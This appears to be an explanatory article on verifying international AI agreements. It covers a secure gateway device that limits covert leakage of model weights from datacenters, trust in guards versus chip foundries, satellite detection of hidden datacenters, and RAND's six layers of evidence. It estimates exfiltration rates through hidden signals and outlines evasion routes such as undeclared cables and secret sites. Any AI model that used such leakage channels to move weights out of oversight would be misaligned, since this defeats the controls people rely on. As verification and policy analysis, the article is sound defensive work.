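At that rate, a 1-terabyte model could be leaked from the datacenter in less than three days. The rate is an upper estimate, since no real service runs at full capacity with an attacker controlling all of its output. But even at one percent of that rate, leaking the model would take only about eight months. The other estimated leaks are much smaller. One is about 1,000 bits a day, which is far too slow for stealing a model but enough for a short message.

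The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. The Prover would record its software versions, the number of requests in each batch and other settings that affect rounding. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's computation repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Cankaya has shown that an ordinary program can imitate an accelerator's rounding for a small model, but it is not yet efficient.

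Nobody had tested the complete gateway in hardware when Cankaya and colleagues published the design. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a datacenter carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built active wardens that run at 100 gigabits per second, so the low speed may be due more to the simulation than to the design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

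### Trust in the building

| Approach | Whose work both sides must trust | What physical security must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the AI chip | The accelerator's designer and foundry | The owner can't open or alter the chip |
| FlexHEG | Makers of the guarantee processor and enclosure; those who sign updates | Nothing bypasses the guarantee processor |
| Secure Gateway Device and MIRI system | Inspectors and guards; each side trusts its own processor suppliers | Nothing leaves the building by another route |

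Cankaya and colleagues write that their design sidesteps the problem of supply-chain integrity. This is largely true for the Verifier, because a Trojan in the Prover's accelerators can't change hashes that a separate device computes. But it isn't true for a Prover that bought its accelerators from a rival and fears that they contain an off switch. The gateway doesn't restrict the contents of incoming requests, so it wouldn't reliably stop a signal that activates the switch.

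Both sides shift much of their trust from the chips to the building. One undeclared cable or radio transmitter would bypass the gateway, so Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters and the machines they touch. Sensors would monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the splitters.

Hidden signals probably can't be eliminated completely. Cankaya thinks keeping them below a few thousand bits per second is much more realistic. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The audit room needs stricter protection because it contains the Verifier's programmable devices alongside the Prover's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

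Guards are easier to check than foundries in some ways. Either side can question or replace them, and teams from different countries can watch one another. But somebody could bribe a guard on any day of a ten-year agreement, whereas a foundry can only alter a chip before delivering it. The inspectors are also a risk to the Prover, since they could be looking for secrets.

The gateway works only while the agreement lasts. If the Prover secretly trained a model and then expelled the inspectors, it could carry the model out on a drive. To prevent this, the Verifier needs evidence of what happens inside the datacenter, such as data from taps on the internal network or an account of how much work the accelerators could have done and how much the Prover declared.

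None of these devices can report on an undeclared datacenter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. That threshold is based on a single analysis, in which an automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and looks like ordinary commercial equipment from outside.

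These results apply to owners who aren't trying to hide their datacenters. If an owner is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Meta's training run on 16,000 H100s falls within that range. A state could therefore pass every audit at its declared datacenters and break the agreement at a secret one.

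### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the think tank RAND, recommend combining technical evidence with human sources. Their 2025 working paper, which had not been through peer review, draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers:

- security features in AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
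- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

As with chips from rival makers, the benefit depends on how independent the layers are. Suppose four layers each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a particular violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent. If two depend on the same guards and always fail together, that chance falls to 78 percent. Network taps and power sensors in the same building could easily fail together, while an intelligence agency's informant probably wouldn't be affected.

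States could start using the human layers soon, because they don't need new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the technical layers until there is much more research and testing. It is unclear how well the human layers would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, but useful as a parallel check.

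Human sources are most valuable for finding undeclared datacenters, where the Verifier has no taps or sensors. A secret site with 50,000 accelerators needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might talk, but a container with 100 needs only a few people, whom a state could choose for their loyalty.
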